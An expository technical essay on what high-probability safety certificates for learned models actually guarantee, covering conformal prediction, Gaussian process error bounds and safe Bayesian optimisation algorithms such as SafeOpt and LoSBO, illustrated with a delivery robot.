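# What high-probability safety guarantees promise when the probabilities come from learned models

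## What "safe with probability 99%" can mean

A probabilistic safety guarantee, or certificate, is a mathematical statement that, under listed assumptions, the probability of a bad event is at most a stated value, called the failure probability and usually written α or δ. Engineers use such guarantees when they cannot derive a system's behaviour from first principles because part of the system is a model fitted to data, such as a network that predicts where the car ahead will be in two seconds or a curve that relates a medical device's settings to the patient's comfort. They want to know how often the model will fail, and they calculate this from data similar to the data used to fit the model.

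The maker of a delivery robot that travels on pavements and crosses streets might certify that it brakes in time for pedestrians "with probability 99%". The robot's software has learned from several thousand measured stops how far the robot rolls after the brakes go on, at a given speed, slope and surface. It uses this to pick a speed that leaves room to stop for anyone who steps out. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports on a crash involving such a robot that hurt several people in October 2026.

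Suppose the certified robot brakes late once in its first week. Whether the maker has broken its promise depends on what the 99% is a share of, and researchers define that in at least four ways.

### Four readings of one number

| Reading | What varies | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The random errors in the training measurements, while the true stopping behaviour stays fixed | If engineers repeated the whole measuring campaign many times, the true stopping distance would fall outside the computed bounds in more than 1% of campaigns |
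| Posterior | The candidate models, each with the weight the learner gives it after seeing the data | Among many robots for which the learner computes "99% safe", more than 1% turn out unsafe |
| Marginal | The calibration data and one new pedestrian, together | Over many fresh pairs of a calibration set and a pedestrian, the robot brakes late in more than 1% |
| Two-level | The calibration data at the outer level, new pedestrians at the inner one | More than a share δ of calibration sets produce a robot whose long-run rate of late braking exceeds α |

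Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, write out the noise reading for algorithms that try settings on a real machine while avoiding dangerous ones. There is an unknown function f, here the stopping distance at each combination x of speed, slope and surface. After t noisy measurements the algorithm computes a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, and the guarantee is

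$$P\left[\ell_t(x) \le f(x) \le u_t(x) \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The function f is fixed, and only the data are random. The 99% therefore applies to whole measuring campaigns, not to individual stops. On average, in at least 99 of 100 campaigns, the bounds hold everywhere and a robot that respects them never brakes late. In the remaining campaigns no guarantee applies, and the robot may brake late once or every day. A single late stop means that the robot came out of one of these campaigns or that some assumption was false, but it does not refute the theorem.

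The posterior reading belongs to Bayesian methods. These start with a prior, the weights given to candidate models before any data, and update it to a posterior, the weights after the data. "Safe with probability 99%" then means that the candidates in which the robot stops in time carry 99% of the posterior weight. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) turns this into a rule for running a robot. The learning software may explore while the probability that its model is locally reliable stays above a threshold, and a separate safe controller takes over when the probability falls to that threshold. For the 99% to match a frequency in the world, the unknown function, here the robot's stopping behaviour, must itself be a random draw from the prior. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*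 (2021) states this as a formal assumption. A city with one robot sees only one draw, so no single event on its streets can show that 99% was the wrong number.

Conformal prediction, a method that sets a safety margin from a model's errors on held-out cases, gives the marginal reading. The held-out cases are the calibration data. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, writes the guarantee as

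$$P_{XYD}\{Y \in \Gamma_\alpha(X)\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where X is the new situation, Y its true outcome, D the calibration set, and Γ the set of outcomes for which the robot prepares. The subscripts matter: the probability averages over all three. It does not require the model to be any good. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could come in any order without a change in their joint probability. But the maker calibrates once and ships, and the average runs over calibration sets that nobody will ever collect.

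The two-level reading deals with that by holding the calibration set fixed. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) states it as a failure rate after calibration of at most α, with confidence at least 1−δ over the calibration sample. By a formula that Colombo takes from earlier work, a marginal guarantee at level α from n independent calibration cases also gives a looser bound of α+γ on this failure rate, with confidence at least $1-e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. With α = 1%, n = 10,000 and γ = 1.5%, the same robot that was "99% safe" on the marginal reading is at least 97.5% safe, with confidence 98.9%.

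Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested both versions on a simulated car that follows another car. The safety margin has to cover how hard the car in front might brake. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a new calibration set of 10,000 accelerations, kept it for the whole trial, and counted how often the car stayed safe over a window of ten control steps. They wanted at least 80% of windows to be safe for at least 85% of calibration sets. The share of trials that reached the 80% target was 52% with the marginal margin and 99.97% with the two-level margin.

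A figure near one half is to be expected, because a marginal guarantee controls the average over calibration sets, and some sets land above the target while others land below it. The two-level margin allowed for braking of 2.10 m/s² on average, compared with 1.56 m/s² for the marginal one, so the following car had to give up about half a metre per second squared of acceleration. That is small compared with the simulation's true worst case of 8 m/s². The overshoot from 85% to 99.97% also means that the correction was looser than necessary. The simulated traffic came from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the experiment tests the logic of the two readings but not whether real traffic satisfies the assumption behind both.

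Which reading is good enough depends on who relies on the guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that warns drivers of danger, with a marginal guarantee on the share of dangers it misses. Luo and colleagues argue that a single driver will rarely face more than one collision, and so has little reason to care whether one missed warning makes another more likely. The owner of a large fleet should care, because a 1% average still allows many vehicles to fail on the same evening after months with few failures. Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between failures in two real driving data sets, which is reassuring for those roads, but the guarantee itself does not rule out such correlation. In the delivery robot example, a pedestrian likewise has little reason to care whether failures are correlated,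 but the city does.

### From one decision to a whole delivery round

On one round the robot may have to decide a hundred times whether to slow down. If each decision is safe with probability 99%, and the decisions are independent, the chance that the whole round passes without a late stop is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

To make a round of 100 decisions 99% safe, the maker must keep the failure probability of each decision to about one in 10,000. If a certificate doesn't specify whether the 99% applies to each decision or to the whole round, the failure probability it allows per decision could therefore differ by a factor of 100.

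Independence is a strong assumption, since the same wet leaves lie on every crossing that day. Even without it, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances, a result known as Boole's inequality. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the inequality to divide a total risk budget among separate constraints. If each of a hundred decisions has a 0.01% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1%, however the failures are correlated. At 1% each, the bound is 100%, which rules out nothing. The share of rounds without a failure could then be anywhere from 99%, if the hundred decisions always fail together, to zero, if every round has exactly one failure.

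The cruise-control experiment shows how quickly the guarantee weakens over time. To keep ten steps safe with probability 80%, Lee and colleagues had to hold each step to a failure probability of about 2.2%, because $0.978^{10} \approx 0.8$. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the 80% covers a tenth of a second of driving. Over one minute, the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of staying safe falls to about $10^{-58}$. The calculation also treats the lead car's acceleration as independent at each step, whereas a real car that is braking hard now will still be braking hard a hundredth of a second later. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover such dependence over time.

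Inputs raise the same problem as decisions. A bound on the stopping distance at 6 km/h on dry asphalt covers one input, which is a much weaker guarantee than a bound that holds at every speed on every surface at once. Fiedler and colleagues warn against confusing the two. The posterior variance, which many methods use to measure uncertainty, describes one input at a time, while safety needs bounds that hold over all inputs and throughout the run. If bounds at a hundred different conditions each have a 1% chance of being wrong, independently, the chance that all of them are right is again 37%. The robot's software adds to the risk because it looks for the highest speed that the bounds allow, so it will tend to find conditions where the bounds are too permissive.

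A marginal guarantee does not hold at each input either. If people on mobility scooters make up 1% of a robot's encounters, and the robot brakes late for all of them and nobody else, it is 99% safe on average. Colombo notes that a guarantee at each input is impossible with finite calibration data and no assumptions about where the data come from.

### Why calibration is not enough

One might hope to avoid all this by asking for something simpler: that the model's probabilities be right. The usual name for that is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain it with a system that reads eye scans: of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should in fact show disease. (The calibration data of conformal prediction share the word, but a margin set on them does not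 make a model's probabilities calibrated.)

A calibrated model can still be useless. In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) gives the example of a forecaster in the Netherlands who announces a 50% chance of rain every day of the year. She is approximately calibrated, but no one can use her forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) notes more generally that a forecaster who always reports the average frequency may be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose an action that suits the situation.

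Suppose the robot passes 10,000 people on the pavement, and 100 of them step into its path. Model A outputs 1% every time. Model B outputs 20% for 500 people, including all 100 who step out, and 0% for the rest. Both are calibrated. If the robot slows down whenever the probability exceeds 5%, then with model B it slows 500 times, including for everyone who steps out. With model A it never slows, and it meets all 100 at full speed. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% makes the robot with model A slow for all 10,000 people, which is safe but impractical for deliveries. Luo and colleagues encounter the same problem when working with guarantees. A warning system that always warns meets any limit on missed dangers, so they also track false alarms.

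What calibration does offer is modest. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines it for a finite set of events as a matter of sums. The predictions $p_i$ are calibrated if

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not. Such predictions tell you how many events will occur, without telling you which. That is enough for a gambler who places the same bet again and again. It is enough for decisions in general, Höltgen shows, if the sums also come out right within each group of cases where the stakes are the same. Model A can fail this. Suppose 9,000 of the encounters are with adults, of whom 45 step out, and 1,000 are with children, of whom 55 do. The total is still 100, as predicted, but the model understates the danger to children by a factor of more than five. If a collision with a child is the worse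 harm, the maker's estimate of total harm will be too low, however well the overall rate checks out.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) takes a more favorable view of calibration, arguing that a decision maker can trust a calibrated predictor and act as though it were the best possible one. With model A, though, this only lets the decision maker choose the better of always slowing and never slowing.

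### What the model cannot see

Some of the robot's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning randomness that would remain even if the engineers knew the process completely, such as which way a startled pedestrian jumps. The rest is epistemic, a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce, such as how well the tyres grip a surface nobody has tested. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines a safe system as one that keeps both expected harm and epistemic uncertainty about harm low, since harm often comes in conditions that nobody expected. Whether an outcome counts as random can depend on what one measures. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette, which had passed for pure chance, well enough to use in casinos. Similarly, a pedestrian's sudden turn may be unpredictable from a distance sensor's data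 but fairly predictable from a camera that tracks faces.

Epistemic uncertainty can also concern the model itself. Misspecification means that no model the learner can represent matches the process that produces the data. Suppose every candidate model has stopping distance growing smoothly with speed, but the real wheels lock on ice above 5 km/h. Then no weighting of the candidates is right, and more data can make the posterior concentrate increasingly on a wrong one.

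Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to fit or calibrate a model and the cases it is used on. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive in a Boston winter. The Tallinn crash may have involved a subtler shift. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the operator attributed the misread traffic signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the car and pedestrian signals. A training set can include thousands of night-time crossings without including that combination.

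These theorems can be correct and still not apply to the software that people run. Fiedler and colleagues examined SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning machines without entering dangerous settings. Its proof is sound, but it needs an upper limit on a certain norm of the unknown function, roughly a measure of how large and how rough the function is. Such a limit is very hard to get from ordinary engineering knowledge. As far as they could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb instead, and so lost the guarantee.

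How often this happens is disputed. Rudner and Toner are pessimistic about conformal prediction. They argue that the assumption that new data resemble old data often fails, that the failure is often impossible to detect, and that the applications where a reliable warning matters most are the ones that violate the assumption. Luo and colleagues think exchangeability is reasonable for many driving problems. They also point out that most of their experiments needed only about 50 examples of unsafe situations, so collecting new ones after a shift is practical. That is a fair answer about the effort of collecting data, but someone still has to notice the shift.

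The model will not necessarily detect that its assumptions have failed, because it calculates its 99% as if they hold, and that number cannot also measure the chance that they are false. Grünwald makes the same criticism of Bayesian inference, which "has no mechanism to distinguish between 'safe' and 'unsafe' inferences". The thesis to test against each method is therefore that the theorems behind these guarantees are usually correct, but what they guarantee about a real robot on a real street depends on assumptions that the learned model cannot check.

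## Gaussian process error bounds and safe optimisation

Gaussian process regression fits a curve to data and gives a standard deviation at every input for how far off the curve may be. Engineers like it for safety work because it can work with a few dozen measurements and a theorem turns those standard deviations into a bound on the error at all inputs at once. The theorem depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure, which causes much of the trouble with these guarantees.

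### From measurements to error bars

Take the delivery robot again. Let f(x) be the clearance, in metres, between the robot and a test dummy once the robot has stopped, where x is the speed at which it was travelling. The engineers first choose a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that expresses how similar they expect the clearance to be at two speeds. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

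$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two speeds are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

The method treats the clearances at any set of speeds as jointly normal random variables with these covariances, usually with mean zero after the engineers have subtracted what they expected. After t noisy measurements, listed in $y_t$, the ordinary rules for conditioning normal variables give a posterior mean and a posterior variance at any speed x:

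$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $K_t$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured speeds, $k_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between x and each measured speed, and λ is the noise variance the engineers assume.

Suppose the engineers have measured once, at 4 km/h, with ℓ = 1 km/h and λ = 0.01. The standard deviation σ is then 0.10 m at 4 km/h, 0.80 m at 5 km/h and 0.99 m at 6 km/h, almost back to the 1 m before any data. The measured values $y_t$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. For a given kernel, the error bars therefore depend on where the engineers measured, and a surprising value does not widen them.

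### The bound, and the number it needs

To use σ for safety, one needs a factor β large enough that

$$P\left[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\,\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

This is the noise reading of "99% safe": f is fixed, and the probability concerns the random measurement errors over a whole campaign. Fiedler and colleagues use a β that a computer can evaluate from the data, which they derive from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

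$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}.$$

(Their main display of the formula lacks a square root on the determinant. The version here agrees with the algebra that follows it in their paper.)

R bounds the noise, which means roughly that measurement errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The determinant grows as measurements accumulate, and it grows faster when they are spread out than when they repeat one another. B is an upper bound on the norm of the true function f in the kernel's function space, and the engineers have to supply it before they start.

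That function space, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains every curve that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, as bumps at different places and of different heights, along with the limits of such sums. For a sum of bumps with heights $\alpha_i$ at places $x_i$, the norm is

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

When the bumps are far apart, the cross terms vanish and the squared norm is the sum of the squared heights. A single bump of height 10 therefore has the same norm, 10, as a hundred widely separated bumps of height 1. Without noise, the error of the fitted curve at x is at most the norm times the standard deviation σ(x).

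An engineer may well be able to say that the clearance will never be more than a metre from what she expected. To bound the norm, she would also have to say how many wiggles the curve has and how sharp they are across the whole range of settings, including those too dangerous to try. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Some yield estimates from sampled values of the function, but these are lower bounds, and a safety guarantee requires an upper bound.

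The settings of their main comparison of algorithms show how much B matters. The noise there never exceeds 0.01, so R = 0.01. With λ = 0.01, δ = 1% and 20 queries per run, R/√λ is 0.1, the data term cannot exceed 20 ln 101 ≈ 92, and everything after B adds only 0.3 to 1.0 to β. Setting B to the true norm of 10 therefore puts β between 10.3 and 11.0. Lowering δ from 1% to one in a million would raise β by about 0.2 at most, while doubling B would raise it by 10. A buyer reading the certificate will look at the failure probability, but the width of the bounds depends almost entirely on B, which somebody had to guess.

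### SafeOpt, step by step

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for problems in which each trial runs on a real machine or patient. The algorithm searches for the setting with the highest value of f while trying only settings where f stays above a safety threshold h.

1. The engineers supply a safe seed, one or more settings that they already know to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how fast f can change per unit of x.
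2. From the data so far, the algorithm computes a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ at every setting on a grid. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, it keeps that one.
3. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if, for some setting x already in the set, the lower bound at x minus L times the distance from x to x′ is still at least h.
4. Within the safe set it makes a shortlist of settings that might turn out to be the best, and of settings whose measurement might enlarge the set. It tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds, adds the result to the data, and goes back to step 2.

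Suppose a robot must keep a clearance of at least h = 0.5 m, and the clearance can fall by at most L = 0.4 m for each extra km/h. The safe set already includes 4 km/h, where the posterior mean is 1.4 m and σ is 0.1 m. The true clearance there is 1.0 m, and it falls by the full 0.4 m per km/h above that speed. If the correct β is 5, the lower bound at 4 km/h is 0.9 m. This is 0.4 m above the limit, so the algorithm admits speeds up to 5 km/h, where the true clearance is 0.6 m. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.2 m, and the algorithm admits speeds up to 5.75 km/h. The true clearance at that speed is 0.3 m, so the robot breaks the limit when the algorithm tries it.

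The algorithm may well try a wrongly admitted setting soon, because the rule in step 4 favours settings with wide bounds, and σ tends to be largest at the edge of the safe set, far from the data. The algorithm also never removes settings from the safe set, so one admitted by mistake stays there even if later measurements correct the curve.

Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant from SafeOpt in a 2016 version that became popular in robotics. Later work added support for several constraints at once, a backup controller, and ways to search in more dimensions. Researchers have used algorithms in this family to tune quadrotors, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation for tremor. These implementations usually replace the formula for β with a constant chosen by rule of thumb. Fiedler and colleagues found that different research groups used values of 2, 3 and 4.

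### What a wrong β does

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bound by itself. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and set β = 2. On average, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

The standard deviation of that count, 3,882, is larger than the average, which suggests that the bounds failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for many others. The likely reason is that the measured inputs, by their description, all lay between 0 and 1, a quarter of the range on which they checked the bounds. Far from the data, the mean returns to zero and σ returns to 1, so with β = 2 the bounds there are −2 and 2. A function that rises above 2 in that region breaks them regardless of the noise.

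They then ran SafeOpt on each function, starting 10,000 runs from random safe settings. They set the safety limit slightly below the function's average and computed the Lipschitz constant from the true function with a 10% margin. For one function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 broke the safety limit. None did when β came from the correct formula with the true norm of 10 and δ = 1%. When they used a norm of 2.5 in the same formula, 1,338 runs broke the limit, whereas a 1% guarantee allows about 100.

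That function was the worst of the 100. The table gives the results for all of them. Final performance is how far each algorithm had climbed from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
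| Formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm overstated as 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and with the understated norm, the worst function's violation rate was more than thirteen times that. The average over all functions was 0.859%, so someone who pooled results from a varied set of test problems would wrongly conclude that the guarantee holds. The owner of a single robot has only one function and cannot tell from the average whether its violation rate exceeds 1%.

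The row for the true norm shows that the theorem is also very cautious. It allows violations in 1% of runs, but none occurred on the 100 functions. This caution kept nearly a third of the runs from getting started.

Avoiding this problem by choosing a norm B that is surely too large can stop the safe set from growing, as the last row shows. After a single measurement at the seed, with λ = 0.01, σ there is about 0.1. The lower bound then lies about 1.0 below the mean with B = 10, and about 2.0 below it with B = 20. Unless the mean at the seed exceeds the threshold by more than that, no neighbouring setting qualifies and the safe set cannot grow. Repeating the measurement at the seed helps slowly, because σ shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. Doubling B therefore means roughly four times as many measurements to reach the same lower bound, and in these experiments the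 algorithm had only 20. The delivery robot would then be tested only at its starting speed, and the test programme would report no safety violations.

Fiedler and colleagues add that it is unclear what "very conservative" would mean here. An engineer who has no idea how large the norm might be cannot tell whether a guess of 20 is much too cautious or reckless.

### When the kernel is also a guess

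In those experiments, the Gaussian process at least had the right kernel. In practice, engineers fit the kernel's settings (its hyperparameters), such as the length scale, to the same data as the curve. They usually choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the measurements under the model. With few data, a short and a long length scale can make the measurements about equally probable, but this method returns only one of them.

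The choice of length scale has a large effect on the error bars. In the example with one measurement at 4 km/h, a length scale of 1 km/h gave a standard deviation of 0.80 m at 5 km/h. With the same data, a length scale of 4 km/h gives 0.26 m.

A wrong length scale can also make the theorem inapplicable. A function in the space of a kernel with a short length scale may lie outside the space of a kernel with a longer one. It then has no finite norm in the second space, so no value of B makes the formula valid. Fiedler and colleagues tested a length scale four times too long, using functions from the Matérn family of kernels, which produce rougher curves than the squared exponential. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the average rate cannot exceed the worst function's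 rate, but both are far above 1%. A length scale five times too short mainly hurt performance.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche propose a remedy in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*. Instead of using one length scale, they compute a range that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. They then use the standard deviation for the shortest length scale in that range, since short length scales give wider error bars away from the data. If the bound for a known length scale fails with probability at most ρ, theirs holds with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). This probability is over the length scale and f as well as the noise, because they assume that the length scale is drawn from a known prior and f from the corresponding Gaussian process. They see no comparable way to narrow down the length scales for a fixed f with a bounded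 norm.

They tested the idea on several public data sets, including recordings from a Sarcos robot arm with 21 inputs. The score was the share of test points that fell outside the bound.

| Method | 850 training points | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Average over many hyperparameters ("fully Bayesian") | 0.76 | not computed | not computed |
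| Bound of Capone and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Capone and colleagues define the error bound as √β times σ and set β to 2, so the band extends only 1.41 standard deviations on each side, and even a perfectly specified model would miss about 16% of the true values. The ordinary Gaussian process misses 98% of them for this robot, but that figure overstates how wrong the model is, partly because the band is so narrow.

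The other reason is that their score, as written, compares the band with the measured outputs, which include noise, while σ describes only the uncertainty about the noise-free function. As data accumulate, σ shrinks but the noise stays. Once σ is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, a flawless model misses about 89% of the noisy outputs. This seems to have happened in their results on Boston house prices. When the number of training points rose from 50 to 450, the miss rate of their own bound rose from 0.19 to 0.35, and that of the ordinary method from 0.41 to 0.48.

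Noise probably does not explain all of the 98% miss rate. Even if all 850 measurements were of the same value, σ would still be about 1/29 of the noise's standard deviation, and a flawless model would miss 96%. Measurements of a moving arm with 21 inputs provide far less information about one another, so the fitted length scales most likely made the model overconfident as well. It is harder to tell how much the new bound improves on them, because the score counts only misses. A wider band can therefore never score worse, and the table does not show how much wider the new one was.

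Nor do these experiments test the theorem itself. Its own factor is

$$\bar\beta^{1/2} = \gamma\left(\max_\vartheta \beta^{1/2}(\vartheta) + \frac{2\|y\|_2}{\sigma_n}\right), \qquad \gamma^2 = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\vartheta_i''}{\vartheta_i'},$$

where ϑ′ and ϑ″ are the shortest and longest plausible length scales for each of the d inputs, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If each of the robot arm's 21 length scales were uncertain by a factor of two, γ alone would be about 1,450. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the factor takes very high values. They replaced it with the customary constant, after finding that γ = 1 had been enough in every case they checked. This is a reasonable engineering decision, but it means that the numbers in the table belong to a rule of thumb with better error bars, and not to the certificate.

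Their simulated control task is perhaps more persuasive. They steered a one-joint robot arm towards a target in 100 simulations, using only ten training points. The controller that used their bound reached the desired accuracy, but those that used the other two methods did not.

A simpler, more recent test also found overconfident intervals. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) fitted Gaussian processes with eight different kernels to a simulated system with two state variables, and counted how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. With the squared exponential kernel, they contained it 34.0% of the time. With two Matérn kernels, the figures were 27.0% and 74.5%. Only the intervals from a quadratic kernel, which matched the formula behind the simulation, contained the true value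 every time.

The kernel with 34% coverage explained 91% of the variance and had better accuracy and likelihood than the Matérn kernel with 74.5% coverage. An engineer choosing between the two by either of these usual criteria, accuracy or likelihood, would have picked the more overconfident one. Its typical error was about 0.23 and its average predicted standard deviation about 0.04, so its predictions were routinely wrong by five predicted standard deviations.

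No standard kernel was reliably the safe choice. In a second simulation, of three connected water tanks, the Matérn kernel that had reached only 27.0% coverage before reached at least 99.9% in every tank. The squared exponential kernel reached 99.6% and 97.1% in two of the tanks but 54.3% in the third.

Even so, the full safety method that Tonini and colleagues built on these models never violated a constraint in their simulations. During the first three of twelve rounds of exploration on the simpler system, the intervals covered only 37% of the test points, yet the system stayed within its limits. They describe their certificate as conservative because it guards against the worst case at every step, which may have compensated for the narrow intervals. They also warn that safety depends on calibrated error bars, and suggest multiplying σ by a constant chosen so that at least 95% of held-out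 points fall inside the intervals. This should help, but it restores coverage only on average over the held-out points, whereas the safety argument requires the bound to hold at every state the system visits.

### Doing without the norm, or estimating it

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation or LoSBO, still uses one to decide which safe setting looks most informative, but admits a new setting x′ only if, for some earlier query at x with measured value y,

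$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h,$$

where E is an upper limit on the size of the measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and it cannot fall by more than L|x − x′| on the way to x′. There is no δ: if L and E are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting.

In the robot example, the true clearance at 4 km/h is 1.0 m, so if E = 0.05 m, the highest possible measurement is 1.05 m. With that measurement, LoSBO admits speeds up to 5.25 km/h, where the true clearance reaches the 0.5 m limit. The choice of β no longer affects safety, so engineers can tune it for speed of learning. On the same 100 test functions, with β = 2, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table.

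There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases, though they found none. Their use of the true function to compute L matters more for safety, because a user cannot do the same. If the robot's engineers believed that L was 0.3 when it is 0.4, the same measurement would lead LoSBO to accept speeds up to about 5.7 km/h, where the clearance is just over 0.3 m. SafeOpt made nearly the same mistake with β = 2.

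Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) raise this objection in *PACSBO*, noting that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are both usually unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. Estimating it on the machine would also take trials, which would already have to be safe. Writing for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) answer in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that a limit on the rate of change can come from physics or a detailed simulation. This answer is convincing for a braking curve on dry asphalt, but less so for one that includes ice.

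*PACSBO* instead estimates the norm from the data during the run. The algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, computes the norm of each, and uses the average plus a margin for sampling error as its estimate. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the average norm of these random functions is at least the norm of the true function.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead assume that the true norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. They can then take a value near the top of the sorted list as B. By their formula, about 660 random functions give 99% confidence that B exceeds the true norm with probability 99%. If δ is also 1%, then with the same 99% confidence, the run is safe with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. They tested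 the method on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance and safety than SafeOpt with a guessed norm.

The estimate responds to evidence, since measurements that vary sharply raise the norms of all the functions that fit them. But someone still has to decide how the random functions behave where there are no measurements. Tokmak and colleagues draw the heights of the remaining bumps from a range that the user sets, and a wider range gives larger norms, so the user has to guess the range instead of B. The meaning of the probability also changes, because the true function is fixed, and treating its norm as a typical draw is much like assuming that the function was sampled from a prior.

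Other work relaxes the assumption about noise. The formula for β requires errors with light tails and limits how they can depend on one another. Errors from a distance sensor that reads slightly long for a whole morning and slightly short the next may not meet these conditions. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part due to unexplored regions, which is B times a version of σ, and a part due to noise. It derives the noise part separately for several kinds of noise, including correlated noise. The bound is looser when less is known about the noise. For a grid of 1,000 points, a single point in time and δ = 0.1%, the factor on the noise part is about 5.5 if the tails are light and about 1,400 if only the variance is known.

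Teutsch and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds still need the right kernel and a valid B, and one of their own tests shows how easy it is to get B wrong. Their control example uses the unknown function $e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$ for x between −2 and 2, a kernel with a length scale of about 0.07, and B = 1. The function has a dozen peaks and troughs about 0.31 apart, which is too far apart for kernel bumps of that width to overlap. The squared norm is therefore at least the sum of their squared heights, which is about 4, so the norm is at least 2. With the settings as printed, B is at most half of what the theorem requires. The reported success rate would not reveal the problem, because it counts how often the controller could find an admissible input.

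### The case for a fixed β

SafeOpt with a constant β has tuned real quadrotors and other machines, and Fiedler and colleagues concede that it can be a useful heuristic. They object that however users choose the constant, they get what the paper calls cautious behaviour, without the safety guarantee. Finding a good constant by trial and error may involve unsafe trials, which the algorithm is meant to avoid, and taking one from earlier projects assumes that the new machine resembles the old ones.

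The successes on hardware are consistent with the simulations. With β = 2, the simulated violation rate averaged 3.95% over all 100 functions, and at that rate a laboratory that ran the algorithm 17 times would have an even chance of seeing no violations. Such a record may be good enough for a small quadrotor whose crashes break a propeller. A patient about to have a brain stimulator tuned would want to know whether her response resembles the typical function or the one with 2,862 failures, and she cannot learn that from uneventful runs on other people.

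## Bayesian neural networks and what their posterior probability covers

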